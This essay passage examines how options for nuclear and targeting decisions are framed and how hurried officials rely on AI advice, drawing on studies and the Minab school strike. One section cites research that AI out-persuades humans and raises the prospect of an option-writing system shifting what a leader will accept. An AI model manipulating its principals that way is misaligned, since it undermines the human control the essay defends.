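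A decision to use nuclear weapons meets neither requirement. No president has faced an incoming nuclear attack, so none has learned from experience which responses make an attacker stop. Exercises provide practice, but the feedback comes from whoever wrote the exercise, so a president may mostly learn what the planners believe. Other strategic decisions usually fall short too. A chief executive may buy only a few large companies in a career, and finding out whether a purchase was a mistake can take years, by which time much else has changed.

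Parts of a strategic decision do meet the requirements. An officer who has dealt with hundreds of ambiguous sensor readings may be right to trust a sense that something is wrong with one of them. A pilot can judge whether a route will work. A president could reasonably rely on the officer's and the pilot's first reactions while distrusting her own about whether the country should launch.

She can still use the second half of Klein's method by taking one strike and imagining what the adversary would do an hour later. McNamara did this on the first evening of the missile crisis, when he asked what would follow the first hundred bombing flights. Imagining the response raises the question of whether to launch at all, while comparing strikes side by side draws attention to which is the least bad.

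### How an algorithm can narrow the choice and improve it

Computer scientists have found that narrowing a person's options can improve her decisions under certain conditions. Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez and their colleagues have built several systems that do this. Suppose a person has to say which of 16 kinds of object appears in a blurred photograph. The program removes the unlikely answers, and she chooses from the rest. If it showed her only its best guess, she would have to judge when to trust it, which people do badly.

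The program scores each of the 16 answers. Its designers have already run it on many photographs with known answers to see how low the right answer's score sometimes falls. They use those results to set a cut-off that keeps the right answer on the list in, say, 95 percent of cases. The person then sees every answer above the cut-off, which may be one or two for a clear photograph and ten for a very blurred one.

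Her chance of being right is the chance that the right answer is on the list multiplied by the chance that she picks it when it is there. With invented numbers:

| Right answer stays on the list | She picks it when it is there | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing removed) | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 88% | 84% |
| 80% | 95% | 76% |

Removing some answers helps the person choosing because she has fewer ways to go wrong, but removing too many hurts because the right answer is more often missing from the ones she sees. The designers find the best cut-off by trying several and measuring how people do with each.

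Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez tested this kind of system on 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024). People did better when they had to choose from the program's list than when they could choose outside it. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri and colleagues extended the idea to a series of linked decisions by having 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. People who chose from options narrowed by an AI scored about 30 percent higher than those who played alone, and more than 2 percent higher than the AI did by itself.

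If people playing alone scored 100, those with the narrowed choices scored about 130 and the AI alone about 127. Most of the gain came from the AI's skill, and the person's judgement added a little more. The result is still encouraging, because people and software often do worse together than the better of the two does alone.

All of this depends on knowing the right answers. The designers could set the cut-off because they had thousands of labelled photographs, or a game they could run repeatedly. Nobody has a set of past nuclear crises labelled with the correct response. A program could still score a president's options, but no one could say how often its cut-off would remove the best one. The finding that people do better when they can't leave the list depends on the list being reliable, so it should not apply to such a decision either.

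These systems list more options when they are less certain, and a military staff could usefully do the same even without the mathematics. A staff that always shows a leader three options, or software that always displays the top five, gives her the same number however poorly anyone understands the situation. When the warning is ambiguous, she should see a wider range of responses, including more that she can reverse.

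### How to put waiting on the menu

Printing the choice not to launch is the best-supported change to a president's menu, and also the easiest to make. Slovic and colleagues want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. Weiner told Scientific American that advisers should present the choice not to launch with as much visual and spoken support as they give the strikes. A line at the bottom of a page of coloured charts would do little good.

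"Do not launch" and "pause and verify" deserve separate entries because not launching is a response to the attack, while pausing postpones the response until a stated time. In Blair's timeline, an entry for pausing at minute 10 could state that radar should confirm or contradict the satellite warning by minute 15, that the president would then have until about minute 17 to use the silo-based missiles, and that the submarines could still retaliate if she let that moment pass. It could also list who would keep checking the sensors and how they would reach her. She could then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of waiting against those of the strikes.

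Listing the choice not to launch may do some harm, although Weiner sees none. If printing an option makes people more likely to choose it, some will choose it when they should have acted, and Chambers and colleagues count a failure to act in time as one of the two serious mistakes. But leaving the option out also influences the choice, by favouring a launch, which nobody can undo. The fair remedy is to print the option with an honest account of the risks of waiting.

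The evidence for other rules is weaker. The 8-point gap in the Iran survey suggests that a briefer shouldn't open with the largest strike, because it makes every later one seem moderate. The Soleimani case, though only one case, suggests leaving out any plan that the staff would be dismayed to see chosen. SIOP-62 offered fourteen sizes of the same attack, which shows why options should differ in purpose. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends always including genuine non-nuclear options in nuclear menus and requiring time for dissent. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Post would also require wide consultation when a decision isn't urgent.

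If software screens the options, those that involve waiting should bypass the screening, because a ranking by speed or damage would drop them. The staff should also be able to show the leader which options the software removed and why.

Armed forces could test most of these rules in the exercises they already run, in which officials play the president. Half the groups could receive the usual menu and the other half the same menu with an added option to pause, with all other conditions unchanged. A few dozen sessions would be enough to detect a large difference, and the participants would be much closer to the people who would have to choose in a real crisis.

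## How people use AI advice when they are hurried

A briefing usually includes a recommendation as well as a list of options. If an AI system made the recommendation, the leader or an officer on her staff has to decide how much to rely on it, often with little time to check it.

### Automation bias and its opposite

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, including when the advice is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mistakes that this bias causes. An officer makes a commission error by copying a wrong fuel figure from the software, and an omission error by never checking the fuel because no warning appeared.

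People also reject good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and examines how researchers measure both. Efforts to reduce one can easily make the other worse.

Experimenters can measure both by asking for an answer, showing the AI's answer and then asking again. The useful cases are those where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 such cases. The questions are yes-or-no, so exactly one side is right each time.

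| | With time to think | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Person switches when the AI is right (60 cases) | 45 (75%) | 54 (90%) |
| Person switches when the AI is wrong (40 cases) | 10 (25%) | 24 (60%) |
| All switches | 55 | 78 |
| Final answers that are right | 75 | 70 |

In this example, the hurried person accepts more good advice and much more bad advice, and ends up slightly worse off. Readers of a study that reported only the rise from 55 to 78 switches could not tell whether the extra reliance helped or hurt.

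When the answer is a number, researchers often use the **weight of advice**:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. If an officer puts the chance that an adversary will back down at 40 percent, the AI's estimate is 80 percent, and she settles on 60, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway is generally sensible if the advice is independent and well meant.

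Calculating the switching rates requires a known right answer, so the experiments use tasks such as reading medical images. Their results apply to strategic decisions only by analogy.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on how experts use AI advice under time pressure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction shown. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working image-recognition system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

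Overall, the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Hurried experts with the AI were more accurate on average than unhurried experts without it.

The experts also relied on the AI more when they were hurried. Their weight of advice, measured here on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This increase is small, but it is a problem because the experts also moved towards the AI's prediction when it was poor, though less than when it was good.

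Rosbach and colleagues then counted how often experts started on the right side of a medically important threshold, 25 percent tumour cells, and switched to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 percent, and equally often with and without the countdown. Another 29 estimates switched to the right side. So although the AI reduced the experts' average error, it moved more estimates to the wrong side of this threshold than to the right side.

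The 7 percent rate understates how often people follow bad advice, because it is calculated over all 560 estimates, including many in which the AI was right. But some of the experts' 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people give slightly different estimates when they look at the same image twice.

In cases where the AI misled the experts, their average error was 19 points without the countdown and 28 with it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, chance could easily explain the gap. The higher weight of advice is better evidence that time pressure increased reliance.

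### Time before the advice and time after it

A person can be short of time before the AI's advice appears, after it, or both. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of ambulance crews, summarises earlier experiments as showing that people rely more on the AI's answer when they have too little time to look at a case before seeing it. Having enough time afterwards helps them evaluate the answer and reduces blind agreement.

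The rule is plausible, but the studies behind it give it only weak support. For the second half, Hou and colleagues cite *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), which separately varied the time people had before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating counts. The study found nearly the opposite, with people more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to decide after seeing its suggestion. The effect of the time before the suggestion depended on the task.

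For the first half, Hou and colleagues cite *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), which used logic puzzles. When people answered first and then saw the AI's answer, time pressure increased over-reliance only marginally. Swaroop and colleagues say this result probably depends on how rushed people were in each phase.

People who agree with AI advice more often after a longer look may do so for good or bad reasons. Someone with an extra minute may check a recommendation, find it sound and accept it, or may reread the AI's case and talk herself out of a correct first answer. To tell these apart, a study must report agreement with right and wrong advice separately. Because extra time doesn't guarantee scepticism, a leader who gains a minute after the briefing should use it for a specific check, such as asking which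 sensor supports the warning.

Experiments closer to military work also suggest that people check advice less well when they are hurried. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Tatasciore and Loft in which an automated system advised people as they assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds for each decision than when they had 25.

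In another experiment, Rieger and Manzey had people search X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations, but Rosbach and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where time pressure reduced reliance on the aid. Both accounts could be true if hurried participants followed the aid less than unhurried ones but still accepted many of its mistakes.

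### Officers deciding whether to attack

Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators. In each scenario, they had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. Some scenarios had an obvious answer. In others, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops. In half the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation before they decided.

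Participants attacked in about 96 percent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 percent of those that clearly didn't, and 60 percent of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates. They had expected haste to increase over-reliance on the AI, but they can't test that without separate results for right and wrong advice, which they don't give.

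The participants felt slightly less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 to 71 when they had only four seconds. People can feel less responsible without deciding differently, but an officer who feels that a decision is partly the machine's may have less reason to question it, especially if the same pattern holds over hundreds of decisions.

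### Experience and confidence

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the weight of advice was 0.18 lower for pathologists with more than 15 years' experience than for those with less than five. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less. But confidence rose once the AI was present, and those most confident in their AI-assisted estimates tended to rely on it more. A leader's confidence after an AI briefing is therefore a poor sign that she has checked the briefing.

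How much people rely on AI advice also depends on how much they know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did a national-security task with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the best informed. The study predates today's models, but its results suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make officials trust it more without making them better at spotting errors.

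A president usually has little experience with either nuclear alerts or AI advice. Her staff may know more about the AI, but that helps only if they have time to tell her when to doubt it.

### When the option writer also argues for an option

In most of these experiments the AI gave little more than an answer. A language model can also argue for its answer, and may do so better than the people around the leader. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

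Persuading a stranger to donate differs from persuading a president who has advisers and secret intelligence, but the study is still a reason for caution about asking one system both to write the options and to recommend one. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the option writer has to work within what the leader will accept. A persuasive system may be able to change what the leader will accept.

Persuasive explanations can do harm if they also lead people to follow bad recommendations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the style of the AI's explanation changed how much people relied on the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and they were particularly good at telling the two apart when they saw no explanation.

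The most persuasive style also made people much slower to answer, though response times varied widely. A hurried leader could therefore spend limited time on the argument rather than the evidence. Participants in Price and colleagues' simulation did something similar when they watched the assistant instead of the site.

Slovic and colleagues want waiting to get equal treatment as an option. One precaution is to give every option the same treatment and have the model state the main objection to each. A staff could also have one system draft the options and another system or a person recommend one. Neither step would remove persuasion, but the leader would no longer be comparing one well-argued plan with several bare headings.

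### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have.

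The Pentagon's investigation began in March and was still unpublished by mid-October. Advisers to the defence secretary had said they intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that most of what is public about the inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites more than two dozen current and former officials.

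By those accounts, the error began long before any software drew up a list of targets. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound by about 2017, and images from a year later showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An American analyst noted changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

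The AI involved was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff find and organise targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report from March that the military used Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied too heavily on the system and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. If so, they made an omission error by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the intelligence had been checked.

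Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, and told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The available reporting doesn't establish that an AI independently chose the school.

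The legal findings are also contested. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Nobody has reported how long reviewers spent on the target in the Minab school strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* says that preparing a list of proposed targets could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long each review took, because several teams could have prepared the attacks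 in parallel and partly in advance. But officials said that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets.

It is hard to say how much of the error was due to AI, because people working slowly from the same database could also have missed the school. The staff most likely to catch the error were the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job includes mapping where civilians are and proposing less dangerous alternatives. The Pentagon had cut those teams, and none of their members reviewed the site. An officer who approved the target therefore had formal authority over the strike but little to warn her that the record was wrong. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with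 AI.

### Recording one's own judgement first

People who see the AI's answer first may never form their own. An obvious remedy is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as in the two-step procedure that *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested with X-ray images.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time. In one experiment, they first decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They followed the AI less than people who had seen its answer from the start, and they were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. But they also rejected more correct advice, and the two groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

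The AI was right about 37 of every 40 pairs, so general scepticism could help with only the other three. A system that drafts strategic options has no comparable record, so the case for forming a judgement first is stronger, especially when the system recommends something irreversible.

Giving people advice only when they ask for it is a less reliable safeguard. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, people followed the AI more when they had asked for its answer, but less when they had asked for a score of how similar the faces were.

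Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure finished significantly faster when they saw the AI's answer at the start than when they saw it after giving their own. A president can't draft a strike plan during a nuclear alert, but she could state her aim and limits, such as stopping further attacks and sparing cities, before hearing the options. If this took 30 seconds, it would use about 7 percent of a seven-minute window. Her advisers could then compare the recommendation with the aim and limits she stated.

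### Forced pauses and stated reasons

Software can also impose a pause by keeping the approval button locked for a set time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that kept every participant on each case for at least 20 seconds. Because everyone had the same minimum, the results can't show what effect the pause had. Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI more when they had longer after seeing its advice, which is a reason not to expect much from a pause alone.

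A pause of 20 seconds for each of 1,000 targets would add about five and a half hours of work, which staff could divide among themselves. In a seven-minute nuclear decision, a two-minute pause would take more than a quarter of the time. That pause would be worthwhile only if new information, such as radar data, was due to arrive during it.

Having an AI explain its advice may do more harm than good. In an experiment on tutoring decisions reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasoning from the AI significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting in the text had no notable effect. Kokje and colleagues call the wider evidence on explanations very mixed, with some studies finding improvement and others finding no effect or more over-reliance. When time is short, having the AI point to the relevant evidence therefore looks safer than having it write a fluent argument.

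A different remedy is to require the person who approves an action to write down a reason for it, because she then has to look for one. At Minab, a form that required the date of the latest image and the name of whoever had checked it might have exposed the problem, though people might also have filled it in automatically. At a minute per target, the form would have added about 17 hours of staff time for 1,000 targets. For a single strategic decision, writing one sentence on why the recommended option is better than waiting would take well under a minute.

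### Trained challengers and planted errors

Another person, trained to challenge recommendations, can do some of the checking by looking for faults while others prepare to act. The civilian-harm teams did something close to this for targeting. Their absence at Minab is an argument for having them, though nobody can know whether they would have spotted the school.

If a challenger works in parallel with the option writer, hearing the objection takes only a little of the leader's time, perhaps a minute. To be useful in that minute, the challenger needs to get the raw data as early as the option writer does and to have the right to speak uninvited. Advisers seem to lack that right today, since in Blair's account of nuclear conference calls they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The challenger should also use a different AI from the one the option writer uses, or no AI.

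Rehearsals with planted errors take no time during a crisis because they happen in training. An exercise might include a plan that relies on an aircraft already out of action, or a target record that recent images contradict. Trainers would then count how many wrong recommendations people accepted and how many right ones they rejected.

The evidence on how hurried people use AI advice is indirect. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites research in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion showed more automation bias than those who first saw a wrong one. An early mistake may therefore keep people alert. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, although their communication and recall got worse. Officers are more likely to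 carry out a check in a crisis if they have practised it than if they have only read about it.

Planted errors may also lead people to start rejecting good advice if exercises contain far more errors than the real system makes. Kokje and her colleagues found in earlier work that people followed an AI less when they were told it was inaccurate, even though its real accuracy had not changed.

Feedback must also come soon enough to show what went wrong. In Parakh and Feigh's own experiment, 26 people commanded aircraft in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. They had 30 seconds for each decision and learned the final result only at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes. After a bad result, they often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. Trainers should therefore stop the exercise soon after each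 planted error and show the officers which recommendation was wrong and what they could have checked.

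## Rules that reserve the decision for people

Rehearsals prepare staff to question a machine's advice, but they don't determine which decisions people must make themselves. Governments have tried to do that with general promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have made such a promise, and India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. The wording varies, and some versions reserve only the order to fire for people.

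### What the United States has promised

American policy is to keep a human "in the loop". The Pentagon's 2012 definition, written for weapons, describes a system that needs a person to select and authorise specific targets. A system with a person "on the loop" can attack without that person's approval, though the person can stop it. The definition is harder to apply to a briefing, which doesn't itself launch an attack.

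The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised to keep a person in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* notes that this sentence appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation. The concern there was accidents, but the word "informing" makes the promise much broader. It plausibly covers the warning, the assessment and the list of options.

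For a while it was unclear whether the promise still held. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new review because the 2018 one was sufficient. That review came four years before the promise. In May 2026, however, the Trump administration told the NPT's members that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases "for informing and executing the President's decisions".

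The 2026 wording leaves out "all actions critical to". Under the 2022 wording, a person had to take part in every critical step. An official could argue that the 2026 wording requires only one person somewhere in the briefing process. The drafters may have just wanted a shorter sentence, but a staff that wanted to automate most of the work would find the new wording easier to comply with.

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the U.S. Congress declared that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", or the checking of messages from command authorities, which protects the link between the president and the crews. The section also welcomes AI as a way to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. Congress therefore encouraged the use of AI in assessing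 attacks and writing plans, and reserved only the last step, carrying out the president's decisions, for people.

### The statement with China and the votes at the United Nations

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment in government, describes it in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* as a safeguard against handing the decision to a machine. It is the only one of these texts that two rivals agreed to, but it does not define control or cover how the decision is prepared.

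The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including any that use AI. The Pentagon's list of these systems' functions, described earlier, includes monitoring the situation and planning. On that reading, the demand covers both assessment and option writing. The preamble also mentions distorted "decision-making environments", shorter response times and automation bias, so the Assembly was concerned with more than machines launching missiles by themselves.

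The nuclear-armed states did not support the resolution. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

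A state could vote against the resolution and still support human control. Britain and France had promised in 2022, together with the United States, to keep people involved in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* explains that the American delegation objected to a separate resolution, on military AI in general, because it saw a first step towards centralised global control of the technology. Russia says that people play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them.

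Later talks have not closed the gap. In November 2026, a UN conference on autonomous weapons agreed to work on the elements of a possible agreement by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos*. The forum works by consensus, so any country can block a deal. In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states stayed away from the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

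### Which parts of a decision the rules cover

The table shows which parts of a decision each of the four main texts covers. "Probably" marks cases that depend on how one reads a word such as "informing".

| | Assessing the situation | Writing options | Choosing and ordering | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 and 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Only ending nuclear use |
| Section 1638 | No, welcomes AI | No, welcomes AI | Yes | No |
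| US–China statement | No | No | Yes | No |
| UN resolution 80/23 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |

All four cover the launch order, which is also where there is the least disagreement. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate, but still thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

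But the order is also the step that armed forces least want to automate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Dumbacher names nuclear planning, merging intelligence data, and early warning. Outside the nuclear forces, the Pentagon has already used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in Iran, according to War on the Rocks. The strictest agreement therefore covers the step that AI is least likely to take over, while agreements on the earlier steps are vague or have no support from nuclear-armed states.

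Even the American promise about "informing" may not require much. Suppose a model reads the sensor data, writes forty options and removes thirty-seven, and an officer forwards the remaining three to the president. A human was in the loop, but if he had only thirty seconds, he may have just passed the list along, and the experiments on hurried reviewers suggest that he would often accept a mistake. The promise would have more effect if it specified what the officer must be able to see, such as the separate sensor readings and the discarded options, and how long he must have. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines on AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice.

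Rules for conventional weapons have a similar limit. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered the department to revise it by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A bill introduced in June (U.S. Senate, 2026) would put into law a duty to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons and to monitor them. A planning assistant that only recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon, so these rules might not cover it. Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Losing the Loop* that even systems used as analytic tools shape how people take part in a decision.

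### How one person came to decide

American rules also specify which person decides. The president's power to order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement is called **sole authority**, and officers must carry out a legal order. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle traces the first written version of this policy to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper stating that the decision "is to be made by the Chief Executive". The policy rests mostly on tradition and on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for a president to have this power, and that he had it because of history.

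Harry Truman took control back from the officials who drafted his options. He learned of the atomic bomb project only after becoming president in April 1945. On 25 April he read a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Groves began by describing the bomb as a probable way to win the war and save American lives, and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". An air group had trained for the mission, and its first members were about to leave for their overseas base.

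Groves also drafted the order to drop the bombs, which the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved in July. The order named four cities, set the earliest date at about 3 August, and required the air force to drop further bombs as soon as the project's staff had them ready. Knight-Boyle finds no sign that Truman started the process or took part in choosing the targets. Truman could have stopped the bombings and chose not to, so he remains responsible for them. But he had formal authority over a plan already under way, and the memorandum included no alternative. He took direct control of further use that August, after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

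Giving the president sole authority over the bomb meant that generals could no longer use it without asking, but it did not change who wrote the plans. Kennedy had the same authority Truman had claimed sixteen years earlier, and the plans he received were still fourteen versions of one attack.

### Proposals for a second vote

Critics of sole authority worry mainly about the president. Knight-Boyle lists Richard Nixon's heavy drinking before he resigned, Kennedy's strong pain medication, and Ronald Reagan's diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office. She also mentions the pressure a crisis puts on anyone. In a 2023 poll, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

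Several proposals would require someone besides the president to agree to an order to use nuclear weapons. One would require the defence secretary to certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. Another would give a vote to the vice president and the Speaker of the House, neither of whom the president can dismiss. A bill that members of Congress have introduced repeatedly would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Most such proposals would still let the president respond to a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement.

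The argument for a second vote is that two people are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president would order a launch on 10 percent of convincing false alarms. If a second official made the same mistake equally often but independently, only 1 percent of those alarms would lead to a launch. If the official heard the same briefing and repeated the president's mistake 70 percent of the time, 7 percent would still lead to a launch.

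Requiring a second vote also raises the chance of failing to act when a launch is the right choice. If each of the two people would independently approve such a launch 90 percent of the time, both would approve it only 81 percent of the time. Opponents add that an adversary might doubt whether the two would agree, that the second person might be out of reach, and that Congress may not be able to divide the commander-in-chief's powers. Allies who rely on American protection might also worry. Dumbacher raises that concern in discussing limits on the purposes for which the United States would use nuclear weapons, but it applies to any rule that makes a first strike less likely.

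These objections are strong when missiles are in the air and the president has about seven minutes. They are much weaker for a first strike, where the president usually picks the moment and can wait for a second person to study the plan. Dumbacher likewise thinks reform of retaliation is unlikely and limits on a first strike are possible, although few members of Congress have signed the bills.

A second voter would still see only what the staff or the software had prepared. She could reject the chosen strike but not propose a better option, and if the briefing made inaction look disastrous, she would probably approve. The gap between 1 percent and 7 percent in the example depends on where her information comes from. Giving her a separate staff that uses a different model, or no model, could matter as much as giving her a vote.

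### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

A rule that only the president may decide fails if the president is dead or out of contact. Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this through **predelegation**, the advance permission for commanders described earlier. He approved the basic authorisation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had received written instructions. These allowed them to act if an attack was under way and there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor.

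The arrangement made it pointless to attack Washington to prevent retaliation. But it also let a commander, rather than the president, judge whether an attack was large enough and whether the president was really out of reach. A commander could mistake a broken telephone line for the destruction of the capital. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

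The instructions also fixed some of the options years in advance. Under plans that Lyndon Johnson inherited, the death or disappearance of the president in an attack could lead to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. This remained in force, without anyone having to decide on it again, until Johnson's advisers had it changed in 1968. They also had a nuclear response to a conventional attack removed.

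Historians know of these instructions from documents that the government began to release in the 1990s, with passages blacked out. It is still unclear how far commanders could pass the authority down to their subordinates, and how closely each later president examined the instructions he inherited.

### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had the same fear in the early 1980s, when American missiles in West Germany and on submarines could reach them within minutes. Soviet engineers responded with Perimeter, a command system that went on duty in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, insisted that a small crew in a deep bunker had to take the last step in a launch, although people in the West often call the system the "Dead Hand" and imagine that it would start a nuclear war by itself.

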